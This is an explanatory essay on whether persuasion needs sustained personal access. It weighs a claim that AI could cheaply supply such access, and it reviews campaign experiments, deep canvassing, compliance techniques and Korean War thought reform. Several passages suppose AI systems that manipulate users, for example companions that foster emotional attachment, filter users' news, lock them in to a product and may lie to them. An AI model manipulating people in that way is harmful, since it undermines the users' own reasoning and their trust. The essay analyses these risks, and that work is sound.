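# Does persuasion need sustained, personal access to its target?

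## What sustained access means

Persuasion influences what a person believes or does through that person's own thinking and deciding. In 2021 Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher drawing on ideas from Carl Shulman, wrote that existing persuasion is "very bottlenecked on personalized interaction time". On this view, a spouse or close friend can shift someone's opinions more than an advert can, largely because they spend much more time with that person. People can spend that much time with only a few others, while an AI system could do so cheaply with millions.

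Sustained access, which is in short supply, means repeated or prolonged contact with the same person, long enough to learn about them and respond to them. Time with someone tends to bring knowledge of them, and often some control over their daily life, so a claim about the effect of time may really be about the effect of that knowledge or control. "Persuasion" is also ambiguous, since people use it for outcomes as different as changing someone's mind and getting them to sign something reluctantly.

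### Persuasion, manipulation, coercion and compliance

Suppose Ruth opposes a bypass that the council wants to build past her town, and her neighbour Owen wants her to support it and sign a petition. If Owen brings traffic counts and cost estimates, says openly what he wants and leaves her to check the figures, he is using rational persuasion. The test given in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, is that rational persuasion works only if the evidence survives the target's own scrutiny.

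Owen could persuade Ruth without trying to. He might just grumble about his commute every morning until, after a year, she agrees with him. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) count this kind of unintended influence as persuasion when an AI system does it, because a system can change its users' beliefs without anyone having planned it, and because it is hard to say what "intent" would mean for a machine.

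Suppose Owen hides the fact that he owns land along the route, or warns Ruth that the rest of the street will shun her. Most people would call both manipulation, but writers disagree about why. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as influencing someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding. That fits the hidden land well but not the warning, because Ruth can see what Owen is doing when he warns her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) raises this objection to "covert influence" definitions in general, since peer pressure, nagging and guilt trips commonly count as manipulation even though they are hard to miss. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation more broadly, as influence that gets around or weakens the target's capacity to reason. Deception, such as inventing accident figures, is the special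 case in which the manipulator causes false beliefs.

Some of the tactics in the Stanford entry take time. Continual nagging requires more than one visit, and making Ruth doubt her own judgement until she relies on Owen's usually does too. Sustained access may therefore change which kinds of influence are available, as well as how much.

Rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. Owen's figures might all be true and all chosen to suit him. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, use that kind of selective fact-giving as their example of a case where the two can't be sharply distinguished, and they expect anyone told to change another person's opinion to mix them. They use "persuasion" for both, as does much of the research on AI. An experiment that reports a persuasive effect has usually not shown whether rational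 persuasion or manipulation produced it.

Coercion changes Ruth's options without interfering with her reasoning. Kiener's philosophy encyclopedia entry, *Coercion*, separates physical coercion, where force acts on someone's body, such as by locking them up, from volitional coercion, where someone has to act to avoid harm, usually because of a threat. If Owen is also Ruth's landlord and says he will evict her unless she signs, that is volitional coercion. Physical coercion can lead to volitional coercion. Kiener reports an argument that prisoners under the control of guards may feel unable to refuse anything, even when nobody has threatened them.

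Captors can also hold a person and then argue with them, at length and in earnest. *Coercive Persuasion* (Schein, 1961), a study of American civilians whom China imprisoned in the 1950s, coined the term "coercive persuasion" for this mixture. Schein wrote that the prisoners "were coerced into allowing themselves to be persuaded". He preferred his term to "brainwashing", the popular and disputed word for replacing a person's beliefs against their will, because what happened to the prisoners did not fit the picture of a mind emptied and refilled.

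So Ruth signs. If she still thinks the bypass is a mistake, she has complied with Owen's request without changing her belief. If she now thinks the town needs the road, and would say so with Owen out of earshot, her belief has changed. The psychologist Herbert Kelman found this two-way division too coarse. In *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (2006), he looks back on a model he developed in the 1950s, which has three processes. In compliance, the person goes along only while the influencer can observe the behaviour or find out about it. In internalisation, the new view fits the person's own values and no longer depends on whoever supplied it. Identification falls between the two. Ruth would support the bypass because doing so is part of being Owen's friend. She would mean it even when he isn't watching, but her view would depend on the friendship and might not outlast it.

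Kelman developed this middle category partly by thinking about religious conversion, thought reform in China and psychotherapy, which all involve long contact. If he is right, sustained access could produce beliefs that are sincere but last only as long as the access does.

### The five variables

"Access" covers at least five things that usually occur together. The most obvious is hours of contact. With more hours, Owen can present more arguments, and Ruth can raise all of her objections and hear a reply to each.

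The number of separate meetings is a different measure from total hours. Fifty hours spread over a year differ from fifty hours at a week-long retreat because they leave longer gaps between conversations. Those gaps give Ruth a chance to check what she heard, talk to people who disagree, and forget. They also let Owen prepare and come back before the last conversation has worn off. Repetition might help him by itself, since a claim can become easier to believe just by becoming familiar, a possibility that Jones and Bergen raise about machine-written arguments.

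A persuader may also have information about the target. Owen knows that Ruth's mother once waited forty minutes for an ambulance stuck in traffic. If he talks about ambulances for that reason, he is personalising, or tailoring, which means using information about a person to change what he says to them. He could also know it and never use it. Information doesn't strictly require contact, because a campaign could buy a file on Ruth and post her a letter about ambulances without anyone meeting her. A chatbot can collect information by asking questions and storing the answers, which Jones and Bergen list among the reasons such systems might persuade well.

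Responsiveness means answering what the person has just said, which requires no stored information about them. A stranger who knows the traffic figures can be very responsive in a five-minute conversation, while the tailored letter is not responsive at all. "Personalized" in Barnes's phrase could mean either tailored or responsive. This difference matters a lot for AI because any competent chatbot replies to what a user types, but only some remember the user a week later.

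The last element is control of surroundings, meaning power over a person's other contacts, information, daily needs or ability to leave. Owen has almost none as a neighbour but some as a landlord. This control comes in degrees and does not require confining the person. *Extreme Influence*, an encyclopedia entry on thought reform and high-control groups, divides such programmes into confined and non-confined ones and lists control of communication among the mechanisms both share.

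Here is how five familiar cases score. The scores are rough judgements about a typical instance, and several could reasonably be a step higher or lower.

| Case | Hours of contact | Separate meetings | Information about the target | Responsiveness | Control of surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television advert | Low: seconds at a time | High: many showings | Low: a guess at the audience | None | None: the viewer can look away |
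| Doorstep canvasser | Low: minutes | Low: usually one | Low: perhaps a name and a voting record | High | None: the resident can shut the door |
| Spouse | High: years | High: daily | High | High | Medium: shared home, money and friends |
| Prison-camp instructor | High: months or years | High | Medium: what questioning turns up | Medium: replies, but from a fixed doctrine | High: the prisoner cannot leave |
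| Chatbot with memory | Medium: varies with the user | High: whenever the user likes | Medium: what the user has typed | High | Low: the user can close it, but may get much of their news through it |

No two of the five cases differ on only one variable. The advert and the canvasser come closest. Both are brief and involve little knowledge of the target, who can walk away from either, but they differ in the number of meetings and in responsiveness. If canvassers were more persuasive than adverts, the reason might be that canvassers can reply to what people say, or that people tire of an advert by its twentieth showing.

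The bottleneck claim rests on an even weaker comparison, between a spouse and a canvasser, who differ on four of the five features. The spouse's greater influence could come from any of those four, and the table gives no reason to single out time. Adding the prison-camp instructor to the comparison doesn't help, because the instructor and the spouse differ in information, responsiveness and control.

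The cases also differ in ways the table leaves out. In Kelman's model, an influencer's power can rest on control over things the target needs, on attractiveness to the target, or on credibility. Kelman expected control to lead to compliance, attractiveness to identification, and credibility to internalisation. Roughly, a prison-camp instructor has control, a spouse has attractiveness, and a chatbot that gives good answers has credibility. So the cases may produce different kinds of change, and ranking them on a single scale of persuasiveness could mislead even with perfect data.

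Experiments can separate the variables, and this is easier with chatbots than with people because a researcher can switch off a chatbot's memory without changing anything else. Conversation time is harder to isolate, because each extra hour also gives the system more information about the user. Wiping the memory between sessions would prevent this, but users would notice the missing memory and might talk differently.

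### How researchers measure a change of mind

Researchers usually measure persuasion by asking people how far they agree with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100, trying to persuade them, and asking again. In the DeepMind experiments, for example, participants rated their belief about a topic in public policy, finance or health. Some then chatted with an AI model for at least five exchanges, while others turned over cards with fixed information. Everyone then gave a second rating and decided whether to commit to an action in principle and whether to put money behind it. The experiments included these decisions because a person may change their rating without acting on it.

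The people with the cards were the control group, meaning comparable people who do not get the treatment under test. Suppose average support for the bypass rises from 40 to 52 among the residents Owen visits, and from 40 to 45 among similar residents he never visits, because a crash on the old road has been in the news. Owen's visits account for 7 of the 12 points. The result also depends on what the control group gets instead. Akbulut and colleagues gave theirs cards that leaned to one side, as the model did, so their study compares talking to a one-sided model with reading one-sided material. Comparing the model with reading nothing would measure something different, and would probably show a larger effect.

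Owen's effect is 7 percentage points (pp) on the 0–100 scale, which is 52 minus the control group's 45. That is a rise of about 16 percent over 45, not 7 percent. The effect is also an average, so it could mean that every resident moved by 7 points, or that one in ten moved by 70 and the rest didn't move. The second possibility would matter much more to anyone worried about extreme cases.

A rating can be compliance if people say what they think the questioner wants to hear. Kelman designed a test for this problem and reported it briefly in 1958. His participants heard a recorded speaker and then filled in three questionnaires: one that the speaker would see, one that he would not see but that reminded them of him, and one that he would not see and that did not remind them of him. Agreement on only the first is compliance. Agreement on the first two but not the third points to identification,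 and agreement on all three looks like internalisation. Researchers cannot distinguish these from a single questionnaire given straight after a conversation.

Retention is the share of an immediate effect that researchers can still measure later. If Owen's 7 pp effect has shrunk to 3.5 pp after a month, retention is 50 percent. The percentage means little without the starting effect, because keeping 90 percent of 2 pp leaves 1.8 pp, while keeping 40 percent of 10 pp leaves 4 pp. Retention is also harder to measure with sustained access, because the contact may never stop. If Ruth is surveyed while Owen still visits every week, researchers can't tell whether the change in her views is lasting or depends on his visits. They have to survey her again after the visits end.

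Selection is the possibility that the people who changed were already inclined to, so the change is wrongly attributed to contact. Suppose Owen starts a weekly discussion group and forty people join. Twenty rate the bypass at 80 and twenty at 40, for an average of 60. The doubters get bored and leave. After a year the group's average has risen to 80, even though nobody has changed their mind.

Researchers can also add selection through the cases they choose. Schein says that he based his analysis on a very small number of prisoners who had shown extensive and lasting change, and that they were not a representative sample. Such cases can help explain how a change came about, but they can't show how likely the same treatment would be to change another prisoner.

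Random assignment deals with most of this. If researchers choose at random who gets the visits, the two groups should start out alike on average, and a later gap between them is hard to attribute to earlier differences, as long as the researchers also keep track of those who drop out. But nobody can randomly assign people to marriages or prison camps, so the evidence about the longest and closest contact has to come from people who chose it or were chosen for it by someone else.

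## How persuasion methods are ranked by effectiveness

Calling one method of persuasion more effective than another can mean at least six different things, and the ranking of methods depends on the meaning.

Owen could count how many of the people he approaches change their minds, measure how far their views shift, or check whether they still hold the new view when the council votes in six months. If he only needs signatures, he should measure action instead of belief. His budget and free evenings are limited, so the money and time he spends per person also matter.

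The sixth meaning is the ability to instil a chosen belief. Owen may find it easy to make Ruth suspicious of the council but very hard to make her prefer the eastern route to the western one. Barnes draws a similar contrast. Brain damage can leave people convinced that impostors have replaced their family, but it seems much harder to make people that sure of a belief someone else has chosen.

In a hypothetical example, Owen can post leaflets, hold ten-minute conversations on doorsteps, or have people round for dinner every week for a year.

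| | Leaflet | Doorstep conversation | Year of dinners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per person approached | £0.50 | £10 | £500 |
| Share who change their minds | 2% | 10% | 40% |
| Average shift among those who change | 10 points | 20 points | 50 points |
| Average shift among everyone approached | 0.2 pp | 2 pp | 20 pp |
| Cost per mind changed | £25 | £100 | £1,250 |

The dinners rank first for the share of people persuaded and for the size of the change, but last for cost. With £5,000, Owen would change 200 minds using leaflets and four using dinners.

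The claim that contact time is the bottleneck is largely about the last row. If an AI system could match the dinners' effect at £5 a person, each changed mind would cost £12.50, half the price of the leaflets. But this assumes that the dinners work because of the hours of conversation, rather than because guests would feel awkward eating Owen's food while opposing his road.

### Three existing classifications

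Barnes proposed two grades of persuasive AI, with a test for each. In the test for "highly competent" persuasion, a person talks for as long as they like to an AI system that appears as a charismatic on-screen character. They know beforehand that it can fake realistic video and may be lying to them. The system passes if there is about an even chance that, for the next few days, the person would choose it over other sources of information.

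"Moderately competent" persuasion comes in two versions, a companion and an assistant, both tailored to one person. The companion qualifies if, after some months, there is an even chance that the user is emotionally attached to it and that it influences their opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic, opinionated partner would. Its operator must also be able to choose which opinions it conveys. The assistant earns trust by being right about things the user can check. It qualifies if there is an even chance that the user then relies on it for things they can't check, lets it filter their news and becomes locked in to the product.

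These tests are concrete, but the two grades aren't measured on the same scale. A system could pass the "highly competent" test without changing any opinion except the user's opinion of the system. The companion test does cover opinions, but it compares the system's influence with a partner's, and Barnes says that data on a partner's influence is hard to get. An honest assistant that gave good advice could pass most of the assistant test, so a pass would show that a system was well placed to persuade someone, not that it had done so. Because all three tests allow unlimited use, a pass also wouldn't show whether hours of use, tailoring or responsiveness had mattered.

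Barnes argues that the change of mind doesn't have to be permanent either, as long as the person trusts the system above other sources and comes back before the effect wears off. On this view, repeated access can make up for poor retention.

A five-level scale from online discussions of AI risk compares AI systems with human persuaders:

1. The system is less persuasive than a good salesman or someone in the target's personal life.
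2. It is about as persuasive as they are.
3. It matches the most persuasive people in history, such as Steve Jobs, Hitler and Rasputin, and can get someone to devote their life to a cause.
4. It goes beyond them, either by coordinating that kind of persuasion across many people and tailoring it to each, or by getting people to do things they would never normally do, through means that look incomprehensible.
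5. It can make a person do anything their body is capable of.

The scale's author thinks AI has already reached the first level and would be surprised by anything beyond the first version of the fourth.

The levels on this scale measure different things. The third measures how much one person changes, the first version of the fourth adds the number of people reached, and the fifth covers the range of possible actions. The second level is the least helpful for the question of access because it groups a car salesman, who may have an hour with a customer, with a mother who has had decades with her child. The third level has a selection problem. Its author concedes that Rasputin's influence depended heavily on the Russian royal couple's belief that he could heal their son, and that Hitler may have found a public already looking for someone like him.

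The third classification, from an online review of influence research, sorts techniques by how well their results replicate when other researchers repeat the work. It starts from seven principles listed by the psychologist Robert Cialdini. Conformity, obedience to authority and scarcity are in the well-supported tier. Commitment, reciprocity, liking and unity (a sense of shared identity) are in the weaker one.

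This ranking reflects how sure we can be that an effect exists, not how large it is, how long it lasts or whether it changes beliefs. Conformity has the strongest support in the review, mainly from experiments in which people hear a whole group give an obviously wrong answer and then go along with it about a third of the time. Many of them may privately know the right answer, so much of this could be compliance. The effect also depends on the group being unanimous, and a single dissenter cuts conformity to between 5 and 10 percent. A persuader using this technique would therefore need some control over whom the target hears from, which a canvasser doesn't have.

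### Campaign contact

Election campaigns provide some of the best evidence on brief contact, because they approach many strangers and researchers can randomise who gets approached. Kalla and Broockman pooled 40 field experiments from American elections and added nine of their own in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017).

Across existing studies, contact in the last two months before a general election had an average effect of 0.13 percentage points on support for a candidate (95 percent confidence interval −0.29 to 0.55), or about one vote per 800 contacts. The top of the interval is about one vote per 175 contacts.

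The nine new studies concerned doorstep canvassing, where the earlier evidence was thin. In the experiments among them, voters first joined a seemingly unrelated series of online surveys. Canvassers then visited them with either a political message or a placebo conversation, and everyone who had come to the door got another survey. With these studies included, personal contact near a general election had an average effect of 0.58 percentage points, against 0.28 for mail, adverts and other impersonal contact. Both intervals include zero, and they overlap almost entirely. So there is no good evidence that personal contact persuades more voters than impersonal contact near a general election.

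Incompetent canvassing seems unlikely to explain the result, because the same organisation had raised support for its candidate by about 11 percentage points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor. Fatigue from earlier visits also seems unlikely to explain it, because the great majority of voters had received no other persuasive visit. Kalla and Broockman think the party label is a large part of the explanation. In a general election most voters can choose by party, and by the last weeks they have heard the arguments they care to remember.

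Their other results fit this account fairly well. Contact had an average effect of 3.2 pp in ballot-measure campaigns, where voters decide on a policy and no party label appears, and 4.5 pp in primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party. They call both effects clear, although the interval for primaries, −1.4 to 10.4 pp, includes zero. The online review accurately cites this work for the conclusion that campaign contact has negligible effects in general elections, but someone who read only the review would miss the cases where contact worked.

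The timing of contact and measurement also mattered. When campaigns contacted voters more than two months before a general election and researchers measured the result straight away, the average effect was 2.1 pp. Its interval also just includes zero, but leaving out one unusual study raises the average to 3.2 pp and the interval then excludes zero. These effects faded. In one experiment, television adverts for the Texas governor Rick Perry raised his support by 5.4 pp at first but had no detectable effect a week later. Those adverts rank above nearly everything else in the general-election data by immediate change, but last by retention.

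Barnes would respond to fading by persuading people again, which works only if the later contacts still have an effect. The Perry adverts had none when the campaign ran them closer to the election, and Kalla and Broockman found the same pattern with mailed leaflets and with doorstep canvassing in Ohio. Once voters had party cues and competing messages, a method that had worked in the summer no longer worked even for a day. A trusted companion might keep its influence where a campaign loses it, particularly if it also filtered the competing messages, but then some of that influence would come from controlling the person's surroundings.

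These experiments mostly tested single contacts, and Kalla and Broockman allow that a whole campaign may have cumulative effects that one visit doesn't reveal. The results still suggest that contact time isn't the only constraint, because similar conversations by the same organisation moved people by about 11 percentage points in one election and roughly zero in others.

Information about the target may have helped a little. The organisation used its early experiments to work out which kinds of voter were responding, then sent its canvassers to those voters. In a brief, Kalla and Broockman (2017) estimate that in one state this brought in 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting based on polls and intuition would have. Their comparison wasn't randomised, and they warn that the result could be a fluke. The campaign used the information to choose whom to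 talk to, rather than to tailor what it said.

### Deep canvassing

The best case for brief contact comes from deep canvassing, a different kind of doorstep conversation in which the canvasser mostly asks questions and swaps stories. Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably reducing transphobia*, tested conversations of about ten minutes in Miami, where the county had just passed a law protecting transgender people from discrimination. Canvassers asked voters what they thought of the law and played a video with arguments on both sides. Then they asked voters about a time when others had judged them for being different, and encouraged them to compare that with what transgender people go through.

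Of the 501 voters who came to the door, some had this conversation and others had a placebo conversation about recycling. Afterwards, the first group felt about 10 points warmer towards transgender people on a 0–100 "feeling thermometer". By comparison, Americans' feelings towards gay men and lesbians warmed by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The first group was still more accepting in every survey up to three months later.

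The evidence on the law itself is weaker. The two groups supported it equally in the first two surveys. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the placebo group didn't know what "transgender" meant, so they registered a plan to add a definition to the question from the third survey onwards. With the definition, the treated group was 0.36 points more supportive on a scale from −3 to +3, or 6 percent of the scale's length. Everyone then watched an attack advert, and support fell in both groups but the gap remained. Six weeks later, the advert's effect had worn off and the gap was 0.30 points.

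Three later experiments, with 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters in seven places, found smaller effects. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) reports the results as *d*, the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out people's answers are. The Miami result is equivalent to a *d* of 0.16. The new experiments found effects of 0.08 on attitudes to unauthorised immigrants, and 0.08 and 0.04 on attitudes to transgender people. On a yes-or-no question that splits the public evenly, a *d* of 0.08 is about 4 pp.

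The immigration experiment is the most useful one here because it tested the conversation with and without its stories. Some voters got the full version, in which they and the canvasser exchanged stories and the canvasser didn't judge them, while others got the same arguments and corrections of misconceptions without the stories. Arguments alone had a *d* of 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero. The full version's effect on policy views was 0.11 in the first survey, which began four days later, and 0.08 after three to six months, so roughly 70 percent of the effect remained. These estimates are noisy, but political adverts often retain far less of their effect.

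The full conversation lasted 11 minutes on average and the shorter one lasted five, so the extra time might explain the difference. Kalla and Broockman doubted this because longer conversations weren't more effective in their second experiment. There, voters who swapped stories with the canvasser and also watched stories on video changed no more than voters who only watched the video. That suggests the stories matter more than the length of the conversation, and perhaps that voters don't need to tell their own. *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023) also reports support for "perspective-getting", which means hearing about the experiences of someone in the other group.

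Persuaders don't seem to need to be physically present. The third experiment took place by phone, and its effect was only 0.04 among everyone who answered but 0.08 among those who discussed the issue. The new doorstep conversations had effects of 0.10 to 0.12.

So in a single conversation, a stranger with no stored information about a person and no control over their life can produce a change that lasts for months. This is evidence against the claim that lasting persuasion always needs sustained access. It is weaker evidence against the more modest claim that sustained access produces larger changes, since none of these experiments compared ten minutes with ten hours. In the immigration experiment, the contact was brief for the voter, but the organisers spent about two months preparing, including about six weeks trying out scripts on other voters. The same two researchers led all four experiments,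 which measured survey answers and provide little evidence about what anyone did.

### Requests, repetition and advertising

Salespeople and charities often want a person to do something and don't mind what that person believes. The best-known technique for this is foot-in-the-door, which starts with a small request to make a larger one more likely to succeed. Owen might ask Ruth to put a "Safer Roads" sticker in her window and come back a week later with the petition. One explanation is that agreeing to the sticker leads Ruth to start seeing herself as someone who cares about the road. The technique usually takes two requests, which is about the least repeated contact possible.

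Three meta-analyses of foot-in-the-door experiments (Beaman et al., 1983; Dillard et al., 1984; Fern et al., 1986) found average correlations of around 0.17 between receiving a small request first and agreeing to a larger one. Nearly half the studies in Beaman et al. showed no effect or an effect in the wrong direction.

If half of all the people asked say yes and the two groups are the same size, a correlation of 0.17 means that about 58 percent agree when a small request comes first and about 42 percent agree without it. Most fundraisers would welcome a difference that large. The online review calls the effect small because the correlation explains only about 3 percent of the variation in who agrees (0.17 squared is 0.029), which is correct but misleading.

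The same review rates door-in-the-face more favorably. In this technique, the persuader opens with a request so large that the target refuses, then retreats to the one they wanted. Genschow and colleagues (2021) repeated the classic experiment and got 51 percent agreement with the technique and 34 percent without. That gap also corresponds to a correlation of about 0.17, so on average the two techniques look equally strong. Door-in-the-face differs in its effect on behavior. Feeley and colleagues (2012) pooled the studies and found that it reliably increased how many people said yes, but found no statistically significant increase in how many did what they had agreed to do. It works if Owen needs a verbal promise from Ruth, but may not if he needs her to turn up at a meeting.

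Repetition, by contrast, needs neither a reply from the target nor any knowledge about them. People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Dechêne and colleagues (2010) estimated its size at a *d* of roughly 0.4 to 0.5. If truth ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points on a 0–100 scale, repetition would raise them by an average of 8 to 10 points. Fazio and colleagues (2015) found that knowing the right answer doesn't reliably protect people from the effect. Henderson and colleagues (2021) still detected a smaller effect after a month.

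These numbers are large compared with the campaign results, but they mostly come from statements that nobody has a stake in. The effect is weaker for claims that are wildly implausible or that clash with strongly held political beliefs, and there is much less evidence from outside the laboratory. Hassan and Barber (2021) found that the biggest gain comes the second time someone sees a statement, with smaller gains after that. A persuader who only wants familiarity therefore gets much of the benefit from two contacts and has little reason to seek hundreds.

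Agreement with a persuasive message tends to rise over the first few exposures and then fall, a pattern that advertisers call wear-out. At first, people argue back less as the message becomes familiar, but after too many showings they get bored or irritated and start thinking of objections again. Schmidt and Eisend (2015) found diminishing returns of this kind in a meta-analysis of advertising studies.

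Political adverts have little effect even before it fades. Coppock and colleagues (2020) tested 49 of them in 59 experiments with 34,000 people, and the average advert raised a candidate's favourability by 0.049 points on a five-point scale. That is about 1.2 percentage points when the scale's four-point range is converted to 0–100%.

Wear-out limits the number of effective contacts only when the message stays the same. A friend who repeated one argument every day would also become less persuasive, presumably faster than an advert would, but friends can change the subject or answer the objection that came up last time. If sustained access has a special power, it probably comes from this ability to adapt, since repetition alone has most of its effect within a few exposures.

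### Methods compared

The effects in the table below can't be ranked on a single scale because the researchers measured different outcomes in different units. For example, repetition's *d* of 0.5 for trivia statements doesn't mean that it changes political views more than deep canvassing does.

| Method | Contact time | Typical effect | Retention | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign contact within two months of a general election | Seconds to minutes | About 0.1 pp on candidate support | Almost nothing to retain | Strong: many field experiments |
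| Campaign contact earlier in a general election | Seconds to minutes | 2 to 3 pp at first | About zero near election day | Moderate: few studies followed people up |
| Ballot-measure campaigns | Seconds to minutes | 3.2 pp | Little known: studies ran close to the vote | Moderate |
| Political adverts | Seconds | About 1.2 pp on favourability | Poor: one larger effect vanished within a week | Strong on size, thin on retention |
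| Deep canvassing | About 10 minutes | *d* of 0.04 to 0.16, or about 2 to 8 pp on an evenly split question | Roughly 70% after three to six months in one experiment | Strong, but from one research team |
| Foot-in-the-door | Two short requests | Correlation of about 0.17 with agreeing | Unclear | Moderate: many studies, inconsistent results |
| Door-in-the-face | One short exchange | 17 pp more verbal agreement in one replication | Weak follow-through | Moderate |
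| Repeating a statement | Seconds, twice or more | *d* of about 0.4 to 0.5 on truth ratings | Smaller but present after a month | Strong for trivia, weak for political beliefs |
| Indoctrination of prisoners | | | | Weak |
| Religious recruitment without confinement | | | | Mixed |
| Influence of partners, friends and fraudsters | | | | Mixed |
| One conversation with an AI system | | | | Strong |
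| Repeated contact with AI systems | | | | Limited |

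## Coercive persuasion of prisoners

Captors spend more time with a person than any canvasser does, and they have more control over that person than a spouse would. If contact time is what limits persuasion, prisons should have produced some of the largest changes of mind on record. The best-documented cases come from the early 1950s, when China and North Korea held soldiers and airmen captured in the Korean War. China also imprisoned foreign civilians on its own territory, usually accusing them of spying.

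The American journalist Edward Hunter introduced the word "brainwashing" into English with his book *Brainwashing in Red China* (1951). According to Lifton's *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), Hunter was translating *hsi nao* ("wash brain"), a colloquial phrase he quoted from Chinese informants. The Chinese government called the process *szu-hsiang kai-tsao*, which Lifton translates as "thought reform".

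Americans soon used Hunter's word very broadly. Lifton mentions segregationists who blamed support for racial equality on "left-wing brainwashing", and opponents of fluoridated water who made similar charges. *Brainwashing from a Psychological Viewpoint*, a paper from the CIA's files, criticized the word for suggesting special oriental knowledge of drugs and hypnosis. But Hunter remained an authority, and Congress published its consultation with him as *Communist Psychological Warfare (Brainwashing)* (1958).

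Hinkle and Wolff (1956), in *Communist Interrogation and Indoctrination of "Enemies of the State"*, traced the Communists' methods to older police practice, much of it from the tsars' secret police, and to the Chinese Communist Party's training of its own recruits. They found no evidence that psychologists had helped design the methods. Researchers who interviewed released prisoners found no evidence for the popular theory that the Communists had adapted Pavlov's conditioning experiments on dogs.

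### What the captors did

American prisoners of war spent up to about three years in captivity. Hinkle and Wolff attribute the brutality of the first winter mostly to failed supplies and callous guards rather than to a plan for weakening minds. The Chinese then gave the prisoners political lectures. Schein interviewed returning prisoners in 1953 as an Army psychologist, and in *Coercive Persuasion* he recalls concluding that the indoctrination changed few minds but that the captors were good at breaking up the prisoners' loyalties to each other. They planted informers and removed natural leaders, which made it hard to organise resistance.

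The Chinese captors also built up from small requests. Global Dashboard describes how they encouraged a prisoner to admit that America had faults, then to write and sign a list of them, then to share it in a discussion or a radio broadcast. This closely resembles the foot-in-the-door sales technique, except that the prisoner could not leave.

Airmen got much more individual attention because the captors wanted them to confess to germ warfare. Biderman (1957), in *Communist Attempts to Elicit False Confessions from Air Force Prisoners of War*, studied the 235 Air Force men whom China returned after the armistice. About half had faced attempts to extract a false confession. He sorted the pressure into eight methods: isolation, control of what the prisoner could see and hear, exhaustion, threats, occasional kindness, displays of total power, degradation, and enforcement of trivial rules.

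Biderman left beatings off the list because he thought that they were unnecessary and that attempts involving them were especially likely to fail. Hinkle and Wolff describe the same interrogations as brutal, often extremely so. But they agree that pain was a poor predictor of results, since some men held out through months of abuse and others gave in after little more than a threat.

A common method was to make a prisoner stand or sit at attention, in one extreme case day and night for a week at a time with only brief rests. Biderman thought this worked because the immediate source of the pain was the prisoner himself, so he used up his willpower fighting his own body instead of the interrogator.

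The civilians' ordeal lasted longer. Lifton gives terms of one to five years for Westerners in these prisons, and Schein gives three to five for the group he focused on. Interrogators questioned them at night, and sometimes chained their legs or locked their hands behind their backs for days. At some stage, each prisoner went into a bare cell with about eight others, many of them further along in their reform. From morning until bedtime, the cellmates listened to lectures, discussed Marxist texts and criticised members of their group. The lectures alone could take up 56 hours a week, according to Hinkle and Wolff. That is about 2,900 hours over a year, compared with 156 for Owen's weekly three-hour dinners.

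The cellmates did much of the bullying and much of the teaching. When a prisoner came back from an unsatisfactory interrogation, they might surround him and shout accusations for hours, a practice prisoners called "the struggle". Some beat him or kept him awake. Others sincerely wanted to help him, because they now believed in communism or because they thought giving in was his only way out.

### Unfreezing, changing and refreezing

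Schein organised these experiences using a three-stage model that the psychologist Kurt Lewin had developed for groups and organisations. The model treats a belief as a balance of forces. Ruth's friends oppose the bypass and she likes to see herself as standing up to the council, but she also hates the traffic. Owen can strengthen the forces on one side or weaken those on the other. Small changes won't achieve much, because Ruth will compensate for them.

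Unfreezing means upsetting a person's balance until he wants to change. Prison staff held back letters, or passed on only the upsetting ones, and allowed only Communist news. Inmates needed a guard's permission for even the most trivial acts. Schein thought that hunger, cold and lost sleep mattered less than losing everyone who shared the prisoner's beliefs or respected who he had been. The authorities seem to have wanted genuine reform, and they reduced the pressure when a prisoner looked close to psychosis.

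This stage relied heavily on controlling the prisoner's surroundings. Owen, by contrast, couldn't stop Ruth's friends from continuing to tell her that her objection was sound. It also required people who knew the prisoner. He had to write and rewrite his life story, and his cellmates could use it to find things he felt guilty about. They even gave a political meaning to taking up too much room while asleep. The time needed varied enormously. Hinkle and Wolff knew of people already inclined to conform who still resisted on some points for years.

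Captors could add pressure by making a prisoner act before his attitudes changed. If he denounced a close friend, he then had a strong motive to believe that the friend deserved it. Schein writes that confession and attitude change are separate in principle, but in most of his cases each reinforced the other.

An unfrozen prisoner wants to change but may not know what to believe instead. In the changing stage, the persuader supplies the new belief through arguments, information or people to imitate. This took close attention, because someone had to notice what the prisoner still didn't accept. Cellmates noticed platitudes and parroted answers, and they had names for common evasions, such as "spreading a smoke screen". Hinkle and Wolff compare the interrogator to a therapist with a desperate patient. The interrogator knew the prisoner's life history and, during isolation, was the only person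 the prisoner talked to.

The new belief also had to connect with one the prisoner already held. Some prisoners told themselves that communism and Christianity were essentially the same. Others reasoned that although they had never thought of themselves as spies, foreigners had done China great harm and they were foreigners.

The Chinese method got round the shortage of persuaders' time by using other prisoners, whom the state didn't have to pay, to persuade each newcomer. Schein writes that the progress of the whole cell depended on convincing the newcomer, so seven or eight cellmates had a reason to spend all day trying to convince him.

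Refreezing is the stage in which the new belief settles in, because it fits the person's other views and the people they care about approve of it. Inside the prison, someone who gave in won approval readily. They suddenly had friends, and might move to an easier cell and teach other prisoners. Once prisoners were released, their captors could no longer control what the people around them approved of. Former prisoners talked to friends, read back issues of magazines and checked what their captors had told them. Hinkle and Wolff estimated that within months the former prisoners returned to roughly the beliefs they had held before prison. Kelman's idea of identification would predict this.

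Lifton described the environment instead of the sequence. His eight themes are:

- Milieu control: controlling what people hear from others and, ideally, what they say to themselves.
- Mystical manipulation: staging events that look spontaneous and seem to serve a higher purpose.
- The demand for purity: dividing the world into good and evil, and pressing people to purge the evil in themselves.
- The cult of confession: requiring constant disclosure, including of things that never happened.
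- Sacred science: treating the doctrine as beyond question and also as scientifically exact.
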